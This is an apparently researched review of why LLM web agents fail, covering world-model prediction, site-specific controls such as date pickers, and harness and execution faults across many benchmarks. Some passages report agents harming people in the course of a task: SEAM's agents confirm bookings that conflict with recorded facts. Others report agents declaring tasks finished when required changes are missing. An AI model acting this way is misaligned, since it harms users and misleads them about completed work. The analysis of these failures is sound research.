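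One-step scores can also make a model look better than it is, because some errors, like the wrong flight date, only cause serious problems later. *GUI-CC* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations of world models for graphical interfaces did not test whether predictions stay consistent when each predicted screen becomes the input for the next. Li, Wang and colleagues let agents act inside a trained world model of WebShop and then replayed the same actions in WebShop itself. On average, 20.1% of the tasks succeeded, compared with 30.2% when the agents worked in WebShop from the start.

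The newest general model tested on WebWorld-Bench is Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025. Even *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, from September 2026, used GPT-4o as its main general model. The agents that now complete over 90% of Online-Mind2Web run on later models. The older models' scores probably understate how well the later ones predict pages, though we can only guess by how much.

None of the benchmarks weights outcomes by importance, either. A model loses as much for predicting the wrong position for a menu as for failing to predict that a card will be charged. A separate dataset, WebGuard, does cover the prediction of risk.

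### Why training might leave a gap

Language models learn mostly from text, and web text consists largely of individual pages, with little record of how actions on one page lead to another. A saved copy of a checkout page contains the words "Pay now" but not the page that appeared when somebody pressed the button. To record such transitions, Xiao and colleagues took roughly 680,000 web addresses from collections of training text, filtered them, and sent programs to the remaining sites to click buttons and fill in forms at random. This produced 293,000 trajectories.

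This explanation has a limit, because people write a great deal about the consequences of using websites. Refund policies, help pages and complaints about double charges describe what certain buttons do. If the explanation is right, models should know that paying costs money but be worse at predicting which page follows a particular click. The tests above mostly measure how well models predict the next page, while the argument about costly mistakes depends on whether they know consequences such as being charged.

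Recorded trajectories show only some of the outcomes an agent needs to foresee. As *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* notes, a trajectory shows the one action taken on each page and what followed. It doesn't show what the other buttons would have done, and an agent has to compare those alternatives to choose well. Recordings of successful runs leave out even more, because they seldom include a serious mistake and its result.

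Something similar may explain a bias that Xiao and colleagues report in their own model, which predicts outcomes that are too favourable to the agent's action. They had removed every step that produced no visible change, and from one of their three main sources of trajectories they kept only the successful ones. Such data contains few examples of clicks that do nothing. They don't trace the bias to this filtering, but it would be a natural result. The bias is a problem for a tool meant to warn agents, because the predictions that matter most are those in which the action goes wrong.

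How well a model predicts an action's outcome also depends on what it is trained to produce. Chae and colleagues argue that a model learns little from reproducing whole pages, because most of each page repeats the last one, so they trained theirs to describe only the changes. *DynaWeb* (2026) also predicts a description of the changes, then applies it to the current page. The clearest evidence comes from *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, which trained Qwen3-8B in two ways on the same data. The version trained to write out the whole next page scored 47.8% on the paper's matching test, below the untrained model's 62.9%. The version rewarded for descriptions that distinguished the true outcome from the alternative scored 80.8%.

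Training on transitions raises scores. Two small models trained on WebShop transitions reached 77.2% and 79.1% exact matches, better than any of the general models. WebWorld-8B scores 70.1% for factuality, against 26.9% for Qwen3-8B. These gains do not by themselves show that the untrained models didn't know how websites behave.

However, another result from Xiao and colleagues suggests that the model already had much of the knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 worked examples of reasoning about what an action changes, without the million trajectories, and its factuality score rose to 50.2%, closing more than half of the gap to WebWorld-8B. Five hundred examples are too few to teach a model how the web works, but they can teach it how to set out an answer and remind it to think about the action's effect. Xiao and colleagues attribute the low scores of the open models to mismatched output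 formats. GPT-5's gain of 20 points from three examples in WebShop seems to have the same explanation. The remaining gap, about 20 points for Qwen3-8B, is a better estimate of how much the missing transitions lower the score.

### When the screen does not contain the answer

A prediction can also fail because the model has not seen the fact that decides the outcome. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tests this with 800 matched pairs of situations in Android apps. In each pair, the screen and the next action are identical, but a hidden difference changes the action's result. In the simplest case, the result of pressing "paste" depends on what the user last copied. A model gets credit only if it predicts both results in a pair correctly.

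Two world models built for app screens got none of the pairs right from the screen alone. This was almost inevitable, because both cases in a pair gave the model the same input but required different answers. When given the hidden fact, the models got between 84% and 100% right, depending on the type of fact. These scores overstate how well the models predict outcomes, because the added text also stated what the fact implied for the action, leaving them little to do beyond drawing the screen.

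In the intermediate condition, which is the most useful, the models had the full history of the session and could have worked out the hidden fact from it. They got 46% and 51% of the pairs right for copied text, but almost none for timers or for the order of items in a list. The predictions failed even though the information was available, as someone who blames poor foresight would expect. The tests used apps and specialised 8-billion-parameter models, so the numbers may not carry over to a strong general model on a website. But websites have close equivalents of the hidden facts, such as a stored date or the contents of a cart.

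### Knowing the outcome and acting on it

An agent might also be able to foresee an outcome but never think about it. *SEAM* (2026) tests this with bookings that conflict with recorded information about the person concerned. The agent reads the relevant pages on its way to a final review page, where one more click confirms the booking. Separately, the researchers show the same model the same pages and ask it what the record contains, whether anything should stop the confirmation, and whether to proceed.

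When asked whether anything should stop a booking, the models flag the harm, but as agents they often confirm the booking anyway. In 98.8% of the harmful runs where the model did not reason before acting, it never mentioned the recorded fact. The question itself hints that there may be a reason to stop, so the models' answers show that they can recognise the problem when prompted, but not that they would have found it unaided.

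Even so, it changes what the foresight view should claim. Chae and colleagues inferred from models' poor predictions that they lack a world model. In *SEAM*, the models can predict outcomes, at least when prompted, but don't do so in the usual loop of observing a page and choosing an action. On that reading, an agent may buy the second ticket because nothing made it consider what the click would do, though it could have answered correctly if asked. Having the agent reason before each action was not enough to prevent this in *SEAM*. Models that reasoned first connected the recorded fact with the booking and still confirmed it.

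## The view that agents do not know the particular site and its controls

Thinking before a click helps only if the agent knows what determines the click's effect. Some researchers attribute many failures to agents not knowing a site's rules, such as whether a date field puts the day or the month first.

Lutz, Bohra and colleagues (2024) argued early, in *WILBUR*, that an agent without any examples of how to use a site is likely to fail there. They pointed out that even people who know how to use the web have to explore an unfamiliar site before they can do a task there without hitting dead ends. There are more than a billion websites, so no language model can plausibly have memorised them all.

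This view hasn't held up well as a general prediction. GPT-5.4 completes more than 90% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web's live sites. But it may have seen many of those sites in training, so the view could still be right about unfamiliar sites and about rules that rarely appear in web text.

### Rules that differ between sites

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *CI4A* that neither the look of a page nor its code reliably shows restrictions such as the accepted date format or the allowed range of a number. Models don't know these restrictions in advance, so they find them by trial and error.

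*Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (2025) describes an agent that failed to reach a shop's product sub-categories because they were inside drop-down menus. On another site, the agent had to type "Rochester" gradually before it could select the suggestion "Rochester (Pennsylvania)". An agent that enters the whole word at once may never see the suggestion.

Icons can also be hard for agents to interpret. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) quotes a user whose agent couldn't operate a vehicle's settings because the screens had icons and no text.

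Search functions also differ in what they can do. Abuelsaad and colleagues found that their agent sometimes failed to use an advanced search when it needed one, or assumed that every search result met all the user's requirements. Xue and colleagues list wrong or missing filters and sorting among the errors agents make on live sites. OpenAI's Operator used filters better than the other agents they tested, which relied more on broad keyword searches.

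Finally, a site may require steps in a certain order. Lutz and colleagues saw their agent click buttons that the site had disabled until the user filled in a form. On flight sites, typing a city often opens a list of airports, and the field isn't complete until the agent picks one.

Some of these rules are easier to guess than others. An agent that has used one flight site should expect the list of airports on the next. But it can't tell from general knowledge whether 04/03 means March or April on a particular site, so the view is strongest for arbitrary choices like this.

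### Setting one date

The task of booking a flight from Montreal to Boston requires one date, 4 March 2027. Date pickers vary a lot, but the agent may have to deal with all of the following.

Some date fields accept typed text, some only open a calendar, and some do both. The agent must know which kind it is using. If it types into a field that doesn't accept typed text, the field stays empty or keeps its old date, and the agent may type again.

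An agent's choice of method can decide whether it can complete a task. *ClawBench* (2026) describes two agents that had to propose meeting times on the scheduling site Doodle. One passed by clicking each of four dates and typing a time for it. The other, GPT-5.4, tried to use the weekly grid of time slots but couldn't select the cells. It wrote about a dozen scripts to force a selection and gave up after 47 turns without setting any slots.

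An agent that types a date must know whether the site puts the day or the month first. If it types 04/03/2027 for 4 March, a site that puts the month first will accept the date as 3 April. Only the first twelve days of a month can be misread this way. The same site can't accept 25/03/2027 and will probably show an error.

A date field may accept only one format, such as 2027-03-04 or "Mar 4, 2027". The agent must know that format, and also that many sites check the value only when the user leaves the field. By then the agent is working on the next field, so it can easily miss that the date has gone blank or returned to a default.

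**Month arrows.** A calendar usually opens on the current month. In December 2026, the agent has to press the forward arrow three times to reach March, or fewer if each press moves by two months. If it stops a month early, the mistake is unusually hard to notice because only the heading shows it. February 2027 has 28 days and begins on a Monday, so March also begins on a Monday, and the 4th is in the same place in both months.

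If the airline has no flight on 4 March, the calendar may grey out that day. The agent has to recognise that grey means no flight is available. Otherwise it clicks the day, sees nothing happen, and clicks again. Some calendars also fill the last row with days from the next month. If weeks start on Monday, the March page then ends with 4 April, so it has two cells marked 4.

Flight forms often start with a return trip selected, in which case the calendar takes one click for the outward date and another for the return. For a one-way ticket, the agent must change the type of trip first. If it doesn't, and clicks the departure date a second time to make sure, some calendars set a return on the same day and others clear the selection. The search button may then not work, or the results may include return flights.

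Clicking outside a pop-up calendar usually closes it, and some calendars then discard the chosen date, so the agent must know which clicks are safe. If it clicks in the wrong place, the calendar is missing from the next observation, and the element numbers the agent was about to use no longer refer to anything.

Some sites set the date as soon as the user clicks a day in the calendar, but others don't change it until the user presses Apply or Done. An agent that doesn't know a site requires this second step clicks 4 March, sees it highlighted, moves on, and gets results for the old date.

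An agent can find most of these rules if it looks for them. The calendar's heading shows the month, and the results page usually shows the date the site stored. An agent that compared that date with the user's request before paying would catch nearly all of these mistakes. Lack of knowledge is therefore a better explanation for why agents enter wrong dates than for why they go on to book them.

### Reports from 2024

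Date pickers were an early problem. WILBUR, an agent that read web pages as text and used GPT-4 Turbo, completed 53% of WebVoyager's tasks but none of those on Google Flights. Lutz and colleagues report that date pickers on Google Flights and Booking.com were a large source of its errors because the agent tended to get stuck operating them.

The paper's error analysis lists problems with date selectors alongside failures to imitate the Enter key and to act inside frames, which are pages embedded in other pages. It concludes that many failures came from the engineering of the agent, and doesn't treat the problems with date selectors as proof that the model lacked knowledge. It suggests giving the agent ready-made functions for common controls. So although the paper argues for learning each site, it also gives some support to those who blame the software around the model.

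Agent-E, which also read pages as text, did better overall three months later, but it completed only 35.7% of the Google Flights tasks and 27.3% of the Booking.com tasks. Abuelsaad and colleagues describe only one date error, the unnoticed reset on Google Flights.

The agent missed the reset even though its harness checked the page for changes after every action and described them in words, for example that a menu had opened. The paper doesn't say whether the harness failed to report the reset or the model ignored the report. Google Flights also required 53.8 calls to the language model per task, compared with 25.0 across the benchmark. Neither paper counts how many failures involved dates, so these reports show that the problem existed but not how common it was.

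### Testing one control at a time

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests controls separately, which removes most of the planning that a complete booking requires. It covers 97 types of control, from buttons to code editors, in 14 families. Each type has 30 short tasks, for a total of 2,910. Nearly all of the tasks use three popular libraries of ready-made controls, Ant Design, MUI and Mantine. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the tasks and Claude Code built the pages.

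A person then did every task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter recording for comparison. These recordings average 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds. Two more people later each completed all 278 tasks in a sample covering all 97 types.

In one task, the page shows three similar tables, for orders, invoices and payouts. The agent must filter the invoices to show late payments in euros and press that table's Apply button. A program checks the final state, so an agent fails if it chooses the right filters without applying them or if it also filters the payouts.

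The researchers ran the tasks in four observation modes, with a limit of 20 steps. Three modes share a harness and give the model a screenshot with the accessibility tree, a screenshot with numbered boxes on the controls, or a plain screenshot on which it must give coordinates. The fourth mode uses Browser-Use, a separate harness that also supplies page code and can carry out up to four actions in one step. The table gives the average success rates of six models for some of the families.

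| Family of controls | Accessibility tree | Numbered boxes | Plain screenshot | Browser-Use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and navigation | 96.1% | 89.9% | 83.1% | 97.3% | 91.6% |
| Date and time | 76.2% | 65.8% | 59.4% | 83.4% | 71.2% |
| Advanced editors | 67.8% | 49.7% | 46.4% | 83.6% | 61.9% |
| Sliders and other precise input | 53.8% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 74.0% | 59.4% |
| Drag and drop | 72.1% | 31.8% | 57.4% | 29.7% | 47.7% |

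Date and time controls are clearly harder for agents than buttons and links, as the walkthrough would suggest. But agents do much worse at dragging, which has fewer rules to know. Resizing a table's columns is the hardest of all 97 types, with a success rate of 24.4%, although the person needed fewer than two steps to do it. An agent that fails at this probably knows that it should drag the column's edge.

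The hardest date control is the picker for a range of dates and times, at 48.9%. It combines most of the difficulties described above, but it also takes many steps. The person needed 10.5 on average, so an agent that took twice as many would run out even if it eventually worked out the rules.

The differences between modes also limit how much missing knowledge can explain. The models have the same knowledge of date pickers in every mode, yet their average score on date and time controls rises from 59.4% with a plain screenshot to 76.2% with the accessibility tree. Most of that gain presumably comes from better perception and clicking, but some could come from knowledge, because the tree may reveal that a day is disabled or include a hint about the format.

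The controls are also poor examples of obscure local rules, because Ant Design, MUI and Mantine have public documentation and many sites use them. A model that fails on their date pickers was probably trained on text about them. Custom-built controls might be harder, but this benchmark leaves most of them out.

### Five controls in a row

Guan and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why one difficult control matters. If a task requires five controls, and an agent operates each correctly 80% of the time, its chance of getting through all five is

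0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A flight search can easily require an agent to set five controls: the type of trip, two airports, a date and the number of passengers. If the agent set each one correctly 71.2% of the time, the average for date and time controls, it would get all five right about 18% of the time. To finish 80% of such tasks, it would need to get each control right almost 96% of the time.

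The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the agent can't go back and correct them. Real results suggest this is too pessimistic. GPT-5.4 passed 83.8% of the component tasks from plain screenshots, so the calculation predicts a success rate of about 70% for two controls in a row. Yet OpenAI reports 92.8% for the same model on Online-Mind2Web, also from screenshots, and most of those tasks presumably involve more than two controls.

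The difference probably has several causes. Many tasks on live sites need only easy controls, and an agent can often avoid a hard one, for example by changing the search terms instead of moving a price slider. The harnesses also differ. Guan and colleagues didn't use OpenAI's own interface for computer use, and they acknowledge that this may have lowered their scores. They also leave open how well scores on single controls predict success on whole tasks.

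### Missing procedures, missing commits and faults of aim

To find out why agents failed, Guan and colleagues labelled the failed runs in two ways. A program gave each of 8,864 failures from five models an initial label based on the type of control, then revised it according to the recorded actions. Separately, GPT-5.4 labelled 2,752 failures from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using the action logs and screenshots.

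| Main cause of failure | Program, five models | GPT-5.4 as reader, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the control's procedure | 9.6% | 24.1% |
| Left out Apply, Save or a similar commit | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Lost a temporary state, such as an open pop-up | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Chose the wrong target or the wrong copy of a control | 11.2% | 31.6% |
| Couldn't set a slider or meter precisely | 20.2% | No such label |
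| Failed to carry out a drag | 4.3% | No such label |
| Entered a wrong value | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Repeated actions without progress | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Other or unclear | 8.4% | 0.3% |

The view that agents lack knowledge of controls fits missing procedures best. In editable tables, for example, agents found the right row but didn't know how to start editing the cell or save the change. The view also fits missing commits fairly well, since an agent may not know that a choice is only a draft. Together, these two causes account for 21.2% of failures by the program's labels and 44.1% by GPT-5.4's.

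Aiming errors, which include wrong targets, imprecise sliders and failed drags, make up 35.7% of the program's labels. Wrong targets alone make up 31.6% of GPT-5.4's labels, but its scheme had no separate labels for sliders and drags, so it had to put those failures under other causes. Some of the failures it attributed to missing procedures may be slider failures, in which case the 44.1% figure for missing procedures would be too high.

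When an agent closes a pop-up by mistake, the cause may or may not be missing knowledge of the site. The agent may not know that clicking outside a pop-up calendar closes it, or it may know this but miss the day it was aiming for and click outside the calendar.

A missing commit doesn't always show that the agent lacked knowledge of the site. In the invoice task, the instruction tells the agent to click "Apply filters". An agent that skips this step has been told the rule, so it either planned badly or believed it had already clicked the button. Researchers could separate these cases from missing knowledge with the substitution test, by telling the agent that the control needs Apply and counting how many of the missing commits disappear.

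The labels are rough. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 20 of the failures and changed the labeled cause in five. One case looked like a simple loop, in which GPT-5.4 mini repeated for all 20 steps that a column of cards was already in the right order. It had misread the picture showing the required order. More than half of the failed runs (55.8%) ended in repeated actions, and these loops were about as common for one cause as for another, so seeing an agent click the same date over and over reveals little about what went wrong.

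The table's totals combine all the controls. A date picker has more rules than a slider and needs less precision, so missing knowledge probably accounts for a larger share of the failures on dates than of the failures overall.

### Why FineState-Bench gives much lower scores

*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 2,209 items from desktop, web and mobile screens, including 115 date pickers. All eight models tested scored 0.0% on date pickers, far below the 71.2% average for date and time controls in the tests by Guan and colleagues.

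The two benchmarks use different tasks. Ji and colleagues show the model one still screenshot and ask it for two points, where the control is and where to act on it to reach the required value. The model can't try again or see what its first click did. In one example, it must change a calendar from 30 November to 25 December 2024. That takes at least two clicks unless the calendar already shows December, but the test allows only one.

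The models are also older and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with small models that specialise in finding things on a screen. The best model reached the exact required state in 22.8% of items across all types of control.

Neither difference fully explains a score of zero, because the table also gives 0.0% for just locating the date picker. GPT-4o located tabs 93.3% of the time, so it should have found at least a few date pickers. The same table has zeros for every model on dropdowns, star ratings and carousels.

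Judging by its other rows, the table seems to cover only about a third of the benchmark. The benchmark contains 115 items in which the model must select a point on a chart, and one model's score for locating the chart is 84.2%. That percentage is impossible with 115 items but matches 32 successes out of 38, and the other scores in the row also fit 38 items. If the part covered has no date pickers, the zeros are empty cells.

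The benchmark's overall results are more informative, and they concern how accurately the model clicks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 11.8% on web pages, 11.9% when given a written description of the target, and 24.7% when given a box showing where to click. Knowing the rules of a date picker would help little in this test, because the model never gets to follow a procedure. Its low scores are therefore not evidence that agents lack knowledge of controls.

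### Unfamiliar sites and apps

Knowing a site also includes knowing where things are on it. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAgentBench*, collected 374 tasks based on questions and problems that people had posted online. The best agent, Manus, completed 35.29% of them, while people completed 69.25%. Li, Gu and colleagues attribute the agents' failures mainly to unreliable tools and a lack of background knowledge about unfamiliar sites. In one failure, the agent reached the right government website but couldn't find the subsection with the data it needed.

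This diagnosis comes from a sample of failed runs, so it doesn't show how much missing knowledge contributes to the gap between agents and people. Some tasks require audio or video, which several of the systems couldn't handle. Most of the tasks are in Chinese, and the people tested may already have known some of the sites.

A better test keeps the task the same and changes only the interface. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) did this with Android apps. The researchers wrote or adapted 100 tasks in ten categories, such as setting an alarm for 6 pm. Agents tried each task in one of 11 apps from AndroidWorld, an established benchmark, and in others from a set of 41 new apps that can do the same thing. A program checked the result in each app, and the researchers confirmed that a person could complete every task.

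All 13 agents in the study did worse in the new apps. The 11 that worked without a separate model for locating controls completed 38.7% of the tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the stronger agents, fell from 81.1% to 52.1% on the tasks from AndroidWorld.

Familiarity is one explanation, and the results for UI Voyager-4B, a small model, support it. In the original apps, it completed 53.9% of AndroidWorld's own tasks but only 23.2% of the newly written ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well on both. This suggests that the small model had practised the established tasks, although the new tasks may also have been harder for it.

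But the new apps could just be harder to use. Tran and colleagues gave each task the same step limit in every app, so agents had less room for error in apps that took more steps to reach the same result. The researchers checked that people could finish the tasks but didn't report whether people also found the new apps harder. Success rates also varied widely among the new apps. Most of these models' training data isn't public, so nobody can say which apps were unfamiliar to them.

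The researchers also tested whether agents lacked a general plan by having another model write a short list of sub-goals from the instruction, without seeing the app. The list raised success by 3.2 percentage points in five categories and lowered it by 3.5 in the other five. Where it helped, it helped more in the original apps, so the gap between original and new apps grew from 14.9 to 18.8 points. This is what we would expect if agents lack knowledge of the site, because a plan such as "open the contact and mark it as a favourite" doesn't include where to find that option in the app. But agents that can't find or hit the right control would also gain little from such a plan.

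Labelling the failures didn't settle what caused them. Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed most of them to planning, while a Qwen model attributed failures in the same runs mostly to grounding and execution. Gemini's labels matched human labels in only 45.1% of cases, and Qwen's in only 36.4%. The six causes the models could choose from also didn't include ignorance of the app.

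## The view that the fault lies in execution and in the software around the model

Giving agents a ready-made list of sub-goals helped little in unfamiliar apps, perhaps because planning was not their main problem. Some researchers argue that agents often plan the right step and predict its result correctly, but misread the page, miss the target element or fail to recover from errors. Others blame the harness, the software around the model, which can turn a correct decision into the wrong click. If they are right, better predictions and site manuals won't help much until execution improves.

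### Agents that follow a human plan

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested this by giving agents a correct plan to carry out. The test used the 104 live-site tasks in the Mind2Web-Live test set and three small models: GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents read pages as text, without screenshots.

The plans came from the steps that experts had marked as essential to each task. GPT-5 nano turned these steps into sub-goals, such as limiting a car search to Audis made between 1992 and 2015, and the researchers corrected the wording by hand. The plans averaged about three sub-goals each.

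With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed every sub-goal in only 38.5% of tasks and succeeded at 36.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. Since the agents failed most tasks even with a plan, bad planning can't be the whole explanation.

The models' own plans weren't bad either. The researchers had GPT-5 nano write plans in ordinary language and in PDDL, a formal notation that states what an action requires and what it changes. The ordinary-language plans left out only 4.2% of the steps in the human plans, and the PDDL plans left out 2.2%. More often, they included extra steps, and 29.4% of the ordinary-language steps matched nothing in the human plan. Agents did only slightly worse with PDDL plans than with human ones.

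### What went wrong in execution

Aghzal and colleagues also compared three ways for GPT-5 nano to specify an action. When it had to write out the action, including the target element, 34.0% of its actions were invalid, often because it invented an element. When it picked from a numbered list of valid actions, only 2.0% were invalid. With a broader set of actions, which included searching Google and going directly to a URL, 3.0% were invalid.

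Fewer invalid actions didn't mean better decisions, however. With the numbered list, an uncertain model tended to pick something arbitrary. With the broader set, it often searched Google and left the site, or made up an address. The researchers counted these errors with the broader set:

| Error | GPT-5 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action changed nothing on the page (share of actions) | 34.2% | 23.6% | 41.2% |
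| Address led nowhere (share of jumps to an address) | 32.0% | 25.3% | 31.2% |
| Action took place outside the required site (share of actions) | 16.7% | 16.9% | 14.7% |
| Agent repeated one action more than three times (share of failures) | 10.4% | 16.7% | 6.7% |

Some of the actions that changed nothing may have been harmless. The broader set of actions includes saving a note for later, which presumably leaves the page unchanged.

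When an agent repeatedly failed at a sub-goal, Aghzal and colleagues let it write one new plan, either from scratch or continuing from the last success. Replanning substantially raised GPT-5 nano's success rate but helped Gemini 2.5 Flash little. The new plans were less like the human plans than the original ones were. The researchers conclude that a model writes more workable plans once it has explored the site.

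That may be true, but replanning also gives the agent another attempt, so a fair control would be a second attempt with the old plan. If the improvement came from exploration, the agent had been missing facts about the site, which supports the view that agents lack site knowledge at least as much as the view that they execute badly.

### What a correct plan leaves out

Giving the agents a human plan is a form of the substitution test. They usually still failed, so planning wasn't all that was missing. But the test doesn't separate the other possible causes, because "execution" in this study covers everything between a sub-goal and its completion, including knowing how a control works and foreseeing what a click will do. The agents took about seven actions per task for three sub-goals, so they had to work out most of the clicks themselves.

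One task was to find deals for the Great Escape, a park run by Six Flags. GPT-5 nano's plan included selecting the park, and the agent reached a page with a park selector. It tried to select "Great Escape Park", but the harness returned only a message that the selection had failed. The agent clicked the selector and tried again twice, with the same result.

This looks like an execution failure, but it has at least three possible causes. The selector may have required a click on an option in the opened list, in which case the agent didn't know how this control worked. The park may have had a slightly different name in the list. Or the harness's select command may not have worked on this kind of menu. A more informative error message would have helped to distinguish these causes, and might have allowed the agent to complete the task.

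In another case, an agent had to filter by the safety department and clicked a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices. This is a grounding error, because the agent matched the word to the wrong control. But an agent that had predicted what the button would open might have avoided it. Aghzal and colleagues take the many actions that had no effect as a sign that the models poorly understand what actions do, which is close to what Chae and colleagues mean by a missing world model.

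The figure of 36.4% has other problems too:

- The researchers checked that the plans were faithful to the original annotations, which doesn't establish that each live site still worked that way. Many of the older Mind2Web tasks were no longer usable when Xue and colleagues checked them.
- GPT-5 nano also judged success. The researchers agreed with its final verdict in 43 of 50 cases they checked, so a few points either way mean little.
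- The models are small. GPT-5.4 completes over 90% of Online-Mind2Web, a related set of live tasks, so it evidently carries out most of its plans.

*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) gives cleaner evidence of execution errors by comparing the step an agent planned with the action it performed. The two matched 89.89% of the time for an agent that planned everything in advance and 82.45% for the standard WebArena agent. In one mismatch that knowledge of the website would not have prevented, the agent meant to scroll down but wrote "direction=down" where the harness accepted only "down".

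### When the harness misplaces the click

*WebFovea* describes a harness fault that could easily be mistaken for the model misreading the screenshot. The harness sent the model full-size screenshots, but the service that ran the model shrank them to three-quarters of their width and height. The model gave coordinates for the smaller picture, and the harness applied them to the full-size page. Each click therefore landed too far up and to the left, often on empty space.

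The developer noticed that none of 1,312 clicks had landed in the right-hand or bottom quarter of the screen. After the correction, the agent clicked within 5 pixels of three targets on one page that it had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels. The corrected version solved 20 of 24 tasks, up from 8. It also included other changes, but the developer attributes most of the gain to this correction.

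According to the instructions, ending text with a line break would press Enter, but the harness never pressed it, which affected 22% of typing actions. The browser also draws some drop-down menus outside the page, so they don't appear in screenshots. In one task, the model clicked the same menu nine times and gave up.

The agent competed in the WebRetriever Challenge 2026, which scores agents on 100 hidden tasks that require finding information on live sites. Its score rose from 31.0 to 57.0 over four submissions, all using Claude Opus 4.6. Roughly 7 of the 26 points gained came from finishing more tasks before time ran out. Each score comes from a single run, and each new version changed several things at once, so the exact effect of each repair is unknown.

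Large differences in score between harnesses are common. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* finds them on WebArena for agents that use the same model, though it warns that most of these reports aren't controlled comparisons. In a controlled comparison in ComponentBench, a score fell from 83.1% to 48.9% when only the observation changed.

But some repairs to a harness also supply knowledge. The repaired *WebFovea* harness converts dates into the format that a browser's built-in date field requires, and it accepts "Vietnam" for a menu entry spelled "Viet Nam". Without those functions, the model would have to know the format or the spelling. An agent can therefore succeed with this harness even if its model lacks that knowledge.

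Better feedback to the model doesn't always help either. The developer added a note whenever an action had changed nothing and tested this on ten tasks in which the agent had been stuck in loops. The agent still solved none of them and used just as many steps. It acknowledged the notes in its reasoning and then repeated the action. This is hard to explain if only the harness is at fault, because the right information had reached the model.

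In *OpenWebRL*, by contrast, removing similar notes lowered success by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on three benchmarks. That model had trained with the notes, which may be why it had learned to use them.

### Failures that start outside the agent

Outdated reference answers and unreachable sites accounted for up to 29 of the 100 public tasks in *WebFovea*'s failure count. The agent's own failures were fewer:

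| Remaining obstacle | Tasks, approximately |
|---|---|
| Picture CAPTCHA, control drawn as an image, or answer that needed a typed address or several pages | 6 |
| Embedded frame, chart or control that the agent couldn't handle | 4 |
| Agent didn't find the path or made a wrong decision | 3 |

By these figures, problems with the benchmark and the network outnumbered the agent's own failures by about two to one, and few of those failures came from bad decisions. But the count uses the best result from all runs, so a task counts as solved even if the agent failed it nine times through a bad decision and solved it once. The table therefore shows what the agent never managed to do, but gives little evidence of why an ordinary run fails.

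In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) tested how agents cope with faults by placing a proxy, a program that relays and can alter web traffic, between the agent and the site. To simulate a network fault, the proxy delayed the page by ten seconds and showed an error page. To simulate a server fault, it returned the kind of error a site gives when something breaks at its end. A person would normally refresh the page in either case. All the agents used GPT-4o. The researchers also repeated the runs with an added instruction to refresh after a temporary error.

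| Success rate | WebArena | REAL (copies of popular sites) | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network fault | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network fault, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server fault | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server fault, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, the average run fell from 12.6 steps to about three with either fault, largely because agents gave up. The instruction recovered nearly everything on WebVoyager, about half or less of the loss on WebArena, and little or nothing on REAL. (For server faults on WebVoyager, the text of the paper gives a much smaller gain than its table.)

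When WebVoyager tasks included network faults, one general instruction raised the agent's score from 2% to 41%, even though the agent could already refresh a page. Without the instruction, it had apparently treated a temporary fault as the end of the task. It hadn't missed a button, and it didn't need to know anything about the particular site. These faults may cause fewer failures in current models, since the agent used GPT-4o, which is more than two years old.

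More recent models still cope badly with faults that are harder to notice. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks on seven self-hosted sites, once normally and once with a change that a competent user could work around. The changes included temporary errors, hidden controls, and messages that falsely confirmed success. Six agents that read pages as text, using models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, lost 22.9 percentage points on average. On a subset of the tasks, people lost 10.0 points on their first attempt.

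In 75% of these agents' classified failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Only 7% ended with the agent stuck, for example repeating the same action. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a false confirmation and stopped without checking the order. It had found the form and filled it in, so better clicking wouldn't have helped, but reading the order page again probably would have.

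Agents that worked only from screenshots failed differently, getting stuck in 57% of their failures. They also did far worse on the unaltered sites, where GPT-5.4 passed about 61% of the tasks when it read pages as text and about 10% when it used screenshots. Yet the same model scored over 90% on Online-Mind2Web, also from screenshots. The tasks differ, but such a large gap between the two screenshot scores suggests that the screenshot harness Yin and colleagues used was at least as much to blame as the model's ability to interpret screenshots.

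These shares describe failures on sites that the researchers had altered, sometimes to mislead the agent, so we can't infer from them how often agents stop too early on ordinary sites. They do suggest that the execution view covers two different problems. Agents that use screenshots with a poor harness often fail because they have trouble seeing and clicking. For strong models that read pages as text, the larger problem in these tests is that they don't check whether an action worked.

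### Changing the website instead

Lù and colleagues go further and argue that agents shouldn't have to use pages designed for people. They propose an "agentic web interface", a separate version of a site for agents. It would send only the information the agent needs and offer high-level actions that work the same way on every site. An agent could then sort a list of shoes by price with one command, without having to find the menu.

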